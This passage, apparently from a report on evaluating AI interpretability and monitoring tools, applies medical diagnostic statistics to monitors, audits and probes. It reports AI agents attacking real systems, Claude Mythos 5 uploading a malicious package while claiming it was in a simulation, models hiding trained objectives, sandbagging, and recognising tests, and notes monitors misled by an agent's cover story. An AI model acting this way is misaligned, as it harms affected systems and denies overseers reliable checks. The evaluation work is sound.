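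The next table shows how strong the correlation could be for the Kimi K3 figures. In its last row, the monitor flagged every session that the reviewer wrongly passes, and the reviewer would have missed every attack that the monitor missed.

| Second reviewer | True flags left | False flags left | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 930 | 54,945 | 1.7% |
| Passes 90% of malicious and 1% of harmless sessions, independent errors | 837 | 549 | 60% |
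| Passes 80% and 5%, independent errors | 744 | 2,747 | 21% |
| Passes 90% and 1%, errors overlap completely | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

Correlation slightly increases the number of attacks caught, because the attacks that reach the reviewer are the more obvious ones. Almost all the harm from correlation comes through false flags.

Errors can also coincide because the same cover story misleads both the monitor and the reviewer. Hall and Thompson quote METR's report on an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. METR used AI to read about 1,300 transcripts and found that one reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent". If an agent describes an attack as an authorised security test, such a reviewer may accept that description, and a probe that responds to the agent's framing may make the same error. A vendor that relies on a second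 stage should therefore run the whole system on one test set and report the error rates of its final output, rather than multiply rates measured separately for each stage.

### How certain the percentages are

A rate of 93% could come from 93 sessions out of 100 or 9,300 out of 10,000. A 95% confidence interval shows the difference. A method for calculating it should produce a range that contains the true rate in about 95% of repeated studies. The Wilson interval works well for proportions. With an observed rate r from n independent cases and z = 1.96, it is

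(r + z²/2n ± z·√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The 95% confidence interval is 86% to 97% for 93 of 100, and 91% to 94% for 930 of 1,000. The false positive rate needs even more care because the buyer will apply it to a huge number of harmless sessions. If the 5.5% came from 11 flags in 200 sessions, the interval would be 3.1% to 9.6%, or 31,000 to 96,000 false flags per million harmless sessions.

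A perfect result also has a margin of error. A monitor that misses 1% of attacks would still catch 300 in a row about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a test with no misses in 300 attacks is compatible with a miss rate of about 1%. When a test finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives the approximate 95% upper limit on the error rate. To show a false positive rate below 0.1%, a vendor therefore needs about 3,000 harmless sessions with no flags.

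Even careful studies can leave it unclear how many examples their error rates are based on. Kramár and colleagues list 33,132 ordinary prompts in their test data but give no count for the harmless cybersecurity prompts. The percentages they report for most of their classifiers fit totals of 149 short prompts and 61 conversations. If those totals are right, the selected probe's 6.7% on short prompts is 10 of 149, with an interval of 3.7% to 11.9%, and its 11.5% on conversations is 7 of 61, with an interval of 5.7% to 21.8%. For long attacks, they list 1,718 test prompts among their sample sizes and elsewhere describe 436 left after removing prompts that matched the training data, but most of the percentages fit a total of 231. Reporting "7 of 231" beside "3.0%" would have made clear which total they used.

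All these intervals assume that the cases are independent. Sessions from the same task are not, since a monitor that recognises an attack on a certain server will probably recognise most variations of it. The usual correction divides the number of sessions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sessions per task and ρ measures how similar the results within a task are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose the 300 attacks came from 10 tasks with 30 sessions each, and ρ is 0.3. The divisor is 9.7, so the 300 sessions carry about as much information as 31 independent ones, and a monitor that missed none of them could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%. Kramár and colleagues made their 17,108 jailbreak test prompts by applying a list of tricks to a much smaller set of attacks, so those prompts raise the same issue.

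*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends that reports on medical AI state how predictions about the same patient depend on one another. Reports on interpretability tools should similarly give the number of tasks, users and sessions, and calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks. The error rate per customer can also be much higher than the rate per session. At a false-positive rate of 5.5% per session, a harmless customer who opens 20 sessions a month has a 68% chance of at least one flag, if the errors are independent. But the errors may be correlated, so a security researcher could be flagged every day while most customers never are.

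Misses are the hardest errors to count in real traffic. If staff check only the flagged sessions, they never learn how many attacks went unflagged. Medical statisticians call this verification bias, and *Bayesian Inference for Incomplete 2x2 Diagnostic Tables* (2026) addresses the incomplete results tables it produces. Checking a random sample of unflagged sessions can remedy this, but the sample must be very large when attacks are rare. In the million sessions above, 70 missed attacks are among the 944,125 unflagged sessions. A random 1% of those sessions would contain 0.7 missed attacks on average, so finding none would prove very little.

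According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI also acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure false negative rates on open-ended real traffic without more targeted evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat a system. Vendors should therefore measure sensitivity mainly on staged attacks, measure the false positive rate on real traffic, and state the source of each figure.

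### Thresholds fixed in advance

A vendor can make almost any monitor look better by choosing the threshold after seeing the test results. Suppose the vendor scores 200 harmless sessions, sets the threshold just above the highest score, and reports a false positive rate of zero. The next harmless session still has a 1 in 201 chance of scoring higher than all 200, so the expected rate is about 0.5%, or 5,000 false flags per million harmless sessions.

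The remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of data, write it into the intended-use statement, and measure the error rates on another set. Kramár and colleagues went further by using ordinary prompts unrelated to coding to help set the threshold, and only coding-related ones in the final test. This resembles a customer applying a vendor's threshold to new traffic.

They took the same care in choosing among versions of a probe, training each design from 100 random starting points and keeping the version that did best on the data used for setting thresholds. Another version would often have done much better on the final test, so a vendor that chose its version by the final test results would have reported a lower error rate than a customer should expect.

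Some vendors may prefer to avoid thresholds by quoting the AUROC, the probability that a random malicious session scores higher than a random harmless one. It averages performance over every possible threshold, including many that no buyer would use. Consider two monitors:

- Monitor A gives 60% of attacks a higher score than any harmless session, and scores the other 40% at random.
- Monitor B scores every attack above the lowest 60% of harmless sessions, but cannot tell attacks from the remaining 40%.

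Both monitors have an AUROC of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless sessions, Monitor A catches about 60% of attacks. Monitor B catches only 2.5%, because that 1% is one fortieth of the 40% of harmless sessions it cannot distinguish from attacks. A buyer could not see this difference from the AUROC alone. On real data, AgentDecept's probe had an AUROC of 0.979 but missed most deceptive runs at a 1% false positive rate.

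Organisers of medical competitions have started to rank entries accordingly. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) describes a contest to detect early cancerous changes in the gullet, which ranked entries by AUROC and by PPV at the threshold that catches 90% of cases. Many entries had low PPVs at that threshold, and the resulting false alarms could erode doctors' trust and prolong procedures, according to the paper.

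Even a perfect AUROC does not establish what a probe is detecting. In the forum post *Probing Is Not Enough*, a probe that scored 1.00 failed further checks, such as deleting the most suspicious part of the prompt. A vendor may include the AUROC, which is useful for comparing designs early in development, but a buyer needs the sensitivity and false positive rate at the threshold that will be in use.

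### Errors in written explanations

Some tools return a written explanation, such as "the model recognised the test and decided to copy the stored answer", instead of a flag. A single accuracy score is a poor measure of these tools because one explanation can contain a true claim, a false claim and a claim that nobody can check, and can also omit the most important fact.

*RAG-TRACE* (2026) evaluates AI-written reports on electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and scores several kinds of error separately. The first score covers reports that apply a diagnostic criterion that fails a check against the measurements or has no numerical rule to check it by. The second covers reports that conflict with an independent measurement program, and the third covers reports that affirm a diagnosis absent from the experts' labels. Withdrawing the faulty criteria leaves the third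 score unchanged, because the diagnoses stay in the report. By analogy, a vendor that deletes unsupported reasons from its explanations has not necessarily corrected the conclusions.

An evaluator can adapt this approach by splitting each explanation into separate statements and checking them against an answer key, for instance one made by planting known faults in models. Suppose the test has 100 incidents, and the key lists four facts that a complete explanation of each should include. The tool explains 80 incidents, making 320 statements in total, and abstains on the other 20.

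| Result | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct statements | 240 | 75% of statements |
| Wrong statements, which the evidence contradicts | 32 | 10% of statements |
| Unsupported statements, which the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts | 48 | 15% of statements |
| Facts missing from the explanations given | 80 | 20% of the 400 facts in the key |
| Facts missing because the tool abstained | 80 | 20% of the 400 facts in the key |

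If each correct statement matches a different fact, the tool supplied 240 of the 400 facts, or 60%. A vendor could report 75% by leaving out the abstentions. Abstaining is better than guessing, but a tool that explains only easy incidents should not get credit for accuracy on hard ones. The report should give results both with and without the abstentions.

Error rates should count unsupported statements separately from correct and incorrect ones. Counting them as correct would let a tool score well by inventing plausible claims, while counting them as incorrect would lower its score for findings that may be true. This matters especially for tools that translate activations into text, since there may be no independent way to check much of what they report.

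Readers act on whole explanations, so the vendor should also report how many contain at least one serious error. The 32 wrong statements could all be in eight explanations, or they could be spread over 32 explanations, 40% of the total. The test should also include some incidents in which the named fault is absent. The share of these in which the tool still describes the fault is analogous to a false positive rate.

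### A one-page reporting form

Medical journals have a checklist for this kind of study, called STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy Studies). It has a 2015 edition and a version for artificial intelligence, STARD-AI. *Gut decisions based on the liver* (2025), a study of bowel cancer screening, reproduces many of the 2015 items. They include the test's intended use, whether researchers planned the data collection before or after testing, how they selected participants, which analyses they specified in advance, and how precise each estimate is.

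The following form adapts these items to interpretability tools. The example uses the two Kimi K3 percentages, but every other entry is invented.

| Item | What the vendor reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Tool, model, versions, and the decision the reading informs | Monitor 1.4 on Kimi K3; selects sessions for review |
| Source of cases | Where they came from, how the vendor selected them, and whether it planned this before testing | Harmless: random sample of one month's traffic. Malicious: staged by outside testers. Planned beforehand |
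| True answers | Who decided them, by what criteria, and whether they saw the readings | Two security engineers who did not see the readings |
| Threshold | Its value, the data used to choose it, and the date | 0.8, chosen on separate data two weeks before the test |
| Unit and grouping | What counts as one case, and how many tasks or users the cases came from | One session; 200 malicious and 2,000 harmless tasks |
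| Counts | All four outcomes, plus exclusions and disputed cases | 930 caught, 70 missed; 550 flagged, 9,450 passed; 40 disputed, listed separately |
| Error rates | Sensitivity and false positive rate, with intervals that allow for grouping | 93% (91–95%); 5.5% (4.9–6.1%) |
| Subgroups | Results by type of case, with planned analyses marked | Harmless security research: 60 of 300 flagged (planned) |
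| Expected workload | Flags per million sessions and PPV at several prevalences | About 56,000 flags at 1 in 1,000, PPV 1.7%; PPV 0.17% at 1 in 10,000 |
| Second review | Results of the complete system on the same cases | 837 of 1,000 attacks and 22 of 10,000 harmless sessions reach a person |
| Written explanations | Correct, wrong, unsupported and missing statements, and abstentions | Not applicable |
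| Interests | Who ran the test, who paid, and who can inspect the data | Vendor ran and paid; buyer may inspect all records |

The hypothetical reviewer passes 22 of the 550 false flags, or 4%, instead of the 1% assumed earlier. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the complete system would have a PPV of about 28%, compared with 60% in the first calculation.

*Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) shows how to make such a form easy to check. For each STARD-AI item, it gives the page with the evidence and marks the item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not applicable. A vendor could do the same and add "not done" as a possible answer, so that gaps are as visible as results.

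Publishing a checklist does not ensure that anyone follows it. *Bayesian Inference for Incomplete 2x2 Diagnostic Tables* cites a before-and-after study that found no change in reporting quality after the STARD checklist appeared. Buyers have more leverage than journal readers because they can make the completed form a condition of payment and ask for the case-by-case results behind it. With those results, a buyer can recalculate every reported rate and try other thresholds.

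## Testing whether the tool improves decisions

A buyer can work out from a completed reporting form how often a monitor errs, but not whether it improves anyone's decisions. UKCTOCS, a trial of ovarian cancer screening, showed that accurate detection does not guarantee better outcomes. To test whether the tool improves decisions, an evaluator compares the decisions people make with it, without it, and with the best cheaper alternative.

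### A fair comparison

Suppose a company wants a tool that helps engineers explain failures of its programming agent. It collects 90 past failures whose causes it has established by experiment and randomly divides them into three groups of 30. For the first group, engineers get only the records. For the second, they also get a language model that reads the records and reruns the agent on edited prompts. For the third, they get the records and the interpretability tool. The engineers have two hours per failure and are not told the causes. They find the right cause of 15 failures with the records alone, 21 with the language model and 22 with the interpretability tool. A vendor who left out the language model could report seven extra successes, even though engineers using the tool explained only one more failure than those using the language model, a difference that could easily be luck.

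The equal time limit matters because people given a new tool often also ask the model more questions, and the extra questions may be what helps. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark of specially trained models, controls for this by comparing each internal method with a prompting method that has the same budget and the same record of questions and answers. It also varies whether the models explain their decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, prompting did at least as well as every internal method. When the explanations were missing or misleading, some internal methods helped, notably gradient-based ones. A buyer should therefore test a tool where the model's own explanations are least reliable, because the tool is likely to help most there.

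A sham control can show whether a tool's reading helps because of its content or only because it is there. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) uses a sham control in which an auditor receives a passage of policy text with normal-looking interpretability evidence from a different passage. If auditors do as well with the swapped evidence as with the real evidence, any benefit of the real evidence comes from something other than the information in it.

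### Simple methods as competitors

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In 2025 the team tested them on a task defined without reference to interpretability, detecting users who ask a model for something harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected a probe built from a few SAE features to work well on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have fewer chances to learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, some with jailbreaks absent from the training data. The test also included harmless requests that contained alarming text, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

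An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature could not separate the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs did help the team notice that the harmful and harmless training prompts were formatted differently, which any probe could have exploited. After these and similar results elsewhere, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

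In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether a practitioner who already has good methods gains anything by adding sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which is closer to a buyer's question. For each of 113 classification tasks, they chose the best of five standard methods on one set of data and scored it on another. They then repeated this with SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. An extra option can lower the score because it sometimes does best on the first set of data by luck. SAEs also brought no average gain when training data were scarce or unbalanced. In direct comparisons, SAE probes did worse than a standard probe when some labels were wrong or when the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

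*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how promising early results repeatedly misled researchers who had hoped to find an advantage for SAEs. The advantage disappeared once they looked hard for a strong simple method. A vendor has less reason to look that hard, so the buyer should choose the method the tool is compared against.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared methods on two tasks, using Google's Gemma 2 models and lists of 500 concepts. The first task was detecting a concept in a passage, scored by AUROC. The second was steering, which here means making the model write about the concept. A language model rated each steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings and is zero if any rating is zero, so a method gets no credit for mentioning the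 concept in gibberish.

| Method | Detection (1 is perfect) | Steering (2 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of further training | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between the average activations of two sets of examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
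| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Using labelled examples to choose the feature made SAEs as good as word counting at detection but did not improve steering. So a vendor who shows that a feature detects a fault accurately has not shown that adjusting the feature will repair it.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs because the published labels were poor. They matched features to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts and kept the 50 best matches in each run. Their SAEs came close to LoRA's steering score, but not to prompting's. This is a real improvement, but it covers only concepts for which the search had found a good feature, and the search also screened features for their likely effect on the output. A customer with a particular concept in mind may find that no feature fits it.

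### Judging interpretability by practical tasks

These results contributed to Google DeepMind's change of direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers should measure progress on tasks with an objective outcome, such as finding a change to the prompt that stops an unwanted behaviour, and should try the simplest methods first. The team regretted spending much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations, because nobody knew what better reconstruction was useful for.

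Its main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had built the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. This is the best kind of evidence for a tool, because the intervention corrected a wrong conclusion that people could have drawn from the 0% figure. The result still needs the usual control, an equally large change in an unrelated direction, because changing activations can itself cause misbehaviour.

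The team also warns that a practical task can be a poor substitute for the real goal. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would do well on a test full of such statements but miss a model that lies without writing them. The team still recommends SAEs for finding things that nobody thought to look for, but thinks a purpose-built set of examples works better once an investigator knows what to look for.

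### Blind searches for a planted fault

In a hidden-objective audit, one group trains a fault into a model and another group tries to identify it without being told what it is. In the best-known exercise, from 2025, Anthropic gave four research teams a model that it had trained to exploit flaws in its reward and to keep this objective secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. With only four teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate from 30% to 95%.

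People cannot play the game again once they know the answer, and expert auditors are hard to recruit. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore reports on an AI agent that played the same game many times. The agent succeeded in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. The agent may succeed less often on other models, because the researchers also used this game to develop it.

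A success story is also weaker evidence if the investigators already knew the answer when they used the tool, so a buyer should always ask whether they did. In the game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team of auditors tried to find which of ten models were hiding their abilities. The researchers tried SAEs on the problem only after the game ended, and they acknowledge that success by people who already know which models are hiding their abilities is not strong evidence that those people would have won the game.

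AuditBench is the largest test so far of whether individual tools help. It consists of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways and used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model with one additional tool at a time and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It repeated every investigation 16 times.

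The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading any activations. It used a second language model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. SAEs from Goodfire's public release helped little on any type of model. Steering the model towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, because steered models often reported faults they did not have and the agent wasted time investigating these.

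Internal tools worked best on the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training against confession. On these models, the average success rate was 46.9% with an internal tool and 40.2% without one. On models with stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the success rate by about four percentage points. A vendor who demonstrates a tool only on easily audited models could therefore report an improvement even if the tool makes audits of harder models less successful.

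The "tool-to-agent gap" is the study's term for the difference between producing good evidence and improving an investigation. In one case, the SAE showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, a useful clue that the model hard-coded answers to tests, but the agent kept asking general coding questions and missed the behaviour. In another, features about AI governance led the agent to a model's hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. Three other tools, however, led to success in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

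The scoring was generous, because a run counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right. A developer would have to follow up the other nine too. But Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. A vendor can reasonably ask for a new test with a stronger agent, as long as the agent without the tool is equally strong.

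Whether a tool helps also depends on the kind of fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender and age in models that handle clinical cases, and counted each request to an internal tool as two of the auditing agent's turns. All three internal tools helped uncover racial bias, but steering reduced the recovery rate by 0.21 on models with an age bias.

### Faults that nobody planted

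In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools on behaviour that arose by itself. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B read a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min) and gave the wrong range for its output in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the two parameters a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30, which showed that the original names had caused it. Experiments like this give researchers a known answer to check a tool against, even if nobody knows what happens inside the model.

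The researchers showed an agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also consult one of three tools: SAEs, a translator of activations into text, or a model that answers questions about activations. None of the tools improved the predictions on either of the two models tested. Using another company's agent did not help, and neither did an overnight automated search for better prompts and settings. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but when the text translator's outputs were checked, they stated a causal link between the two for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

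This negative result deserves extra weight because two of its four authors, Karvonen and Kantamneni, had helped develop tools that failed the test. The result does not cover steering or patching, which the researchers excluded because an agent that could intervene might simply run the experiment. The task is also artificial, since anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens. If a few dozen reruns can establish why a model made a mistake, a vendor's explanation from the model's activations has to be cheaper, faster or available where reruns are impossible.

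### When people read the explanations

Better evidence on how people use explanations comes from medicine. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised study in which clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw an AI model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. The explanations were images showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model. Each clinician viewed nine cases, and some predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

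Jabbour and colleagues found that a standard model's predictions and explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not restore it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians did not recover from the bad advice even when the explanations plainly exposed the fault by highlighting irrelevant signs such as low bone density.

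At face value, the two changes imply that AI advice would do more harm than good if more than 28% of it came from biased models, since 0.28 × 11.3 is about equal to 0.72 × 4.4. Engineers might be more sceptical than clinicians, but a vendor cannot assume that a wrong explanation will look odd enough for them to notice. A user trial should include some readings that the evaluator knows to be wrong.

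A test should also separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and an explanation. The last increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons worked through the three conditions in sequence, so part of the gain may have come from practice or a second look. An interpretability vendor who compares a flag plus an explanation with no tool at all could credit the explanation with an improvement that came from the flag.

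### Counting misses and false alarms together

Running a trial for every monitor would be expensive. For a simple choice between two monitors, a buyer can estimate usefulness from the error rates and the cost of each kind of error. The calculation, which medical researchers call net benefit, is

net benefit = true positives − w × false positives,

where w is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. If a miss costs as much as 100 false alarms, w is 1/100. The result is in units of caught cases. Positive predictive value cannot replace this calculation because it ignores the cases a monitor misses.

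In a hypothetical comparison, two monitors each review the same 100,000 cases, of which 1,000 are harmful. The first catches 93% of the harmful cases and wrongly flags 5.5% of the harmless ones, the rates Goodfire reported for Kimi K3. The second, which is invented, catches 85% and wrongly flags 2%.

| Choice | True positives | False positives | Net benefit if a miss costs 100 false alarms | Net benefit if a miss costs 10 false alarms |
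|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93%/5.5% monitor | 930 | 5,445 | 876 | 386 |
| 85%/2% rival | 850 | 1,980 | 830 | 652 |
| Review every case | 1,000 | 99,000 | 10 | −8,900 |
| Review nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first monitor catches 80 more bad cases but raises 3,465 more false alarms, or about 43 for each extra catch. It is the better choice only if a miss does more harm than 43 false alarms. If an engineer needs 20 minutes to dismiss each false alarm, 43 of them take about 14 hours. A missed attack on a customer's systems would do far more harm than losing 14 hours of work, while a missed shortcut in a small experiment might do less.

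The ranking also depends on how common bad cases are. With 100 bad cases instead of 1,000, the rival has the higher net benefit, about 65 to 38, even if a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. If a miss is only as bad as 10 false alarms, both monitors have a negative net benefit, and the company would do better using neither. A buyer who is unsure how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm, or how common bad cases are, should repeat the calculation with a range of plausible values to see whether the same monitor stays ahead.

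A company that already owns the rival should calculate the benefit of adding the tool to it. Suppose the two monitors together catch 960 bad cases and flag 6,700 harmless ones, counting a case as flagged if either monitor flags it. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, adding the tool raises net benefit from 830 to 893. If a miss is as bad as only 10 false alarms, adding the tool lowers net benefit from 652 to 290. The price of the tool and the computing it needs would further reduce the benefit in both cases.

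### Evidence from developers' own work

Goodfire's project with Ai2 is the most useful published example of a commercial interpretability company helping to repair a model. Ai2's preference training had improved its Olmo model overall but made it more willing to answer harmful requests, such as those presented as part of a story. Ai2 reports that Goodfire traced part of the change to training examples in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer did not.

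The method also found that preference training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change nobody would have thought to test for. The behaviour is harmless, but finding it supports the view that these tools are good at discovery. For the harmful requests, a simpler method might have worked as well. A language model could read the preference data and list every pair in which the preferred answer complies with a dangerous request. To show that its own method improved the repair, Goodfire would have to compare the two at equal cost by removing the examples each one selects, retraining the model each time, and measuring both its refusals and its other abilities.

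In January 2026, Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on models that it had trained to sabotage the company openly. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models. The test did not cover models that conceal their sabotage, and three successes are too few to establish a high detection rate.

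In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. Claude Mythos 5, for example, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic said that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added such tests.

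The whole audit failed here, so it would be unfair to blame interpretability alone. A tool can read only the activations a model produces in the situations someone tests. But interpretability contributed little to the investigation afterwards. It "weakly suggested" that some of Mythos 5's statements did not match its internal state. Investigators learned more by rerunning the model from points in the record with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

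### Are imperfect tools worth having anyway?

Defenders of interpretability can answer that no single check on an AI model is reliable, and that a weak source of evidence still helps if its errors differ from those of the other checks. The Mythos 5 incident offers some support for this. Anthropic's new monitors of written reasoning missed the incident when tested on the record of it, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor that reads activations might not have been misled this way, although nobody has shown this. The Sonnet 4.5 audit offers stronger support, because a crude intervention exposed a problem that ordinary tests had not revealed.

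However, an additional source of information can make a decision worse. Honesty steering in AuditBench led the investigating agent to follow false leads, and clinicians followed biased advice even when the explanation revealed the bias. The argument for imperfect tools is therefore convincing when they supply leads that an engineer can check easily, as in debugging. It is much weaker when a company wants to treat the tool finding nothing as a reason to release a model, because no blind audit so far shows that this is justified.

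A company can measure how much the tool improves its own engineers' decisions. The engineers record a decision about each suspicious run, then review the run again, with the tool's reading in a random half of cases and without it in the rest. Suppose that in 100 cases with the reading, they correct 12 mistakes and abandon 4 right answers, a net gain of 8. In 100 cases without it, they correct 5 mistakes and abandon 3 right answers, a net gain of 2. The reading would then account for about six more correct decisions per 100 cases, though the company would need several hundred cases to rule out chance.

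## Independent replication

In an independent replication, people with no stake in the result repeat the test on data the vendor did not choose. The vendor has the largest stake, but a company that measures how much a tool helps its own engineers also has one, because it chose the tool and paid for it. Both conditions are necessary, because an outside laboratory that rescores the vendor's own test set will not discover that the vendor left out the hard cases, and a vendor's employee who collects new data can still drop an embarrassing result.

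### What each level of replication can find

Suppose a vendor reports that its probe catches 80% of the runs in which a programming agent cheats, and explains that the probe detects when the agent has noticed a shortcut. The weakest form of replication is to rerun the vendor's code on the vendor's data. Getting 80% again shows that the code works and the arithmetic is right, but if the vendor mislabelled some of the records, the rerun will reproduce the mistake.

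Repeating the analysis on new data is a better check than rerunning it on the vendor's records. The replicator collects and labels other runs, then applies the unchanged probe. A result of 55% would suggest that the vendor's figure depended on its choice of records. A result of 80% would support the vendor's error rate but not necessarily its explanation, because a probe that responds to any discussion of tests might do equally well on both sets.

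The strongest form of replication tests the claim with a different method. For example, the replicator could remove the shortcut from the tasks, leave the discussion of tests in place, and see whether the probe stops firing. A conclusion supported by two unrelated methods is unlikely to be an artefact of either. If the methods disagree, someone has to find out which one is wrong. A buyer who only wants an alarm mainly needs the test on new data, but one who will act on the explanation also needs a test that uses a different method.

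*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) partly replicates an influential finding that a language model writing rhyming verse chooses its rhyme word in advance and represents it at the line break. Interventions on open models reproduced the shape of the original curve, but no probe found the planned word at the line break. The mechanism may exist only in larger models, and testing this requires models with more than 2.6 billion parameters. The original study did not report the strength of its interventions or the baseline probabilities, so the replicators had to work out the settings themselves.

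### The genomic tests at Duke University

In late 2006, Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University published a method for predicting which chemotherapy drug would help a patient. Using laboratory-grown cancer cells whose response to each drug was known, they found the genes whose activity best separated sensitive cells from resistant ones. They then built a model that predicted a patient's response from the activity of those genes in the tumour. Developers build probes in much the same way, using a model's activations instead of gene activity.

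Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas wanted to use the method and asked two statisticians there, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, to examine it. The statisticians sent their first questions to Duke within weeks of publication. They could not reproduce the results and said so in print in 2007, but Potti and Nevins replied that the approach was "reproducible and robust".

*Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) describes the Duke team's errors. For the drug doxorubicin, the team listed 23 sensitive and 99 resistant patients in its test data, but the public records it cited contained 94 sensitive and 28 resistant ones. The counts were nearly reversed, which suggested that someone had swapped the labels. If so, an "accurate" test would select the patients the drug would not help. Only 84 of the 122 test samples were distinct, and one appeared four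 times, labelled sensitive once and resistant three times. In the gene lists for other drugs, every entry was off by one row. Even after Baggerly and Coombes corrected this error, four genes listed for the drug cisplatin did not follow from the data, yet the Duke team had cited those genes as evidence that the test made biological sense. A convincing label on a sparse autoencoder feature can likewise make a faulty analysis seem sound.

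By then, three trials at Duke were using the tests to choose patients' chemotherapy. They enrolled 127 people, 56 with breast cancer and 71 with lung cancer. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body on health, describes what followed in *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012). Duke suspended the trials in October 2009 and asked two outside statisticians to review the tests. While they worked, Baggerly reported that all the samples in newly posted validation data were mislabelled. Duke's leaders did not pass his report on to the reviewers, for fear of biasing them. The reviewers could not find a description of the methods detailed enough to replicate the papers, but still judged the approach "viable and likely to succeed", and the trials resumed in February 2010.

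In July 2010, more than 30 statisticians and bioinformatics scientists wrote to the director of the National Cancer Institute, and Duke suspended the trials again. Duke later concluded that the tests were invalid and ended the trials. The reviewers had come from outside the university, but they depended on the investigators for information, and their report repeated the investigators' incorrect statement that no trial was using one of the tests.

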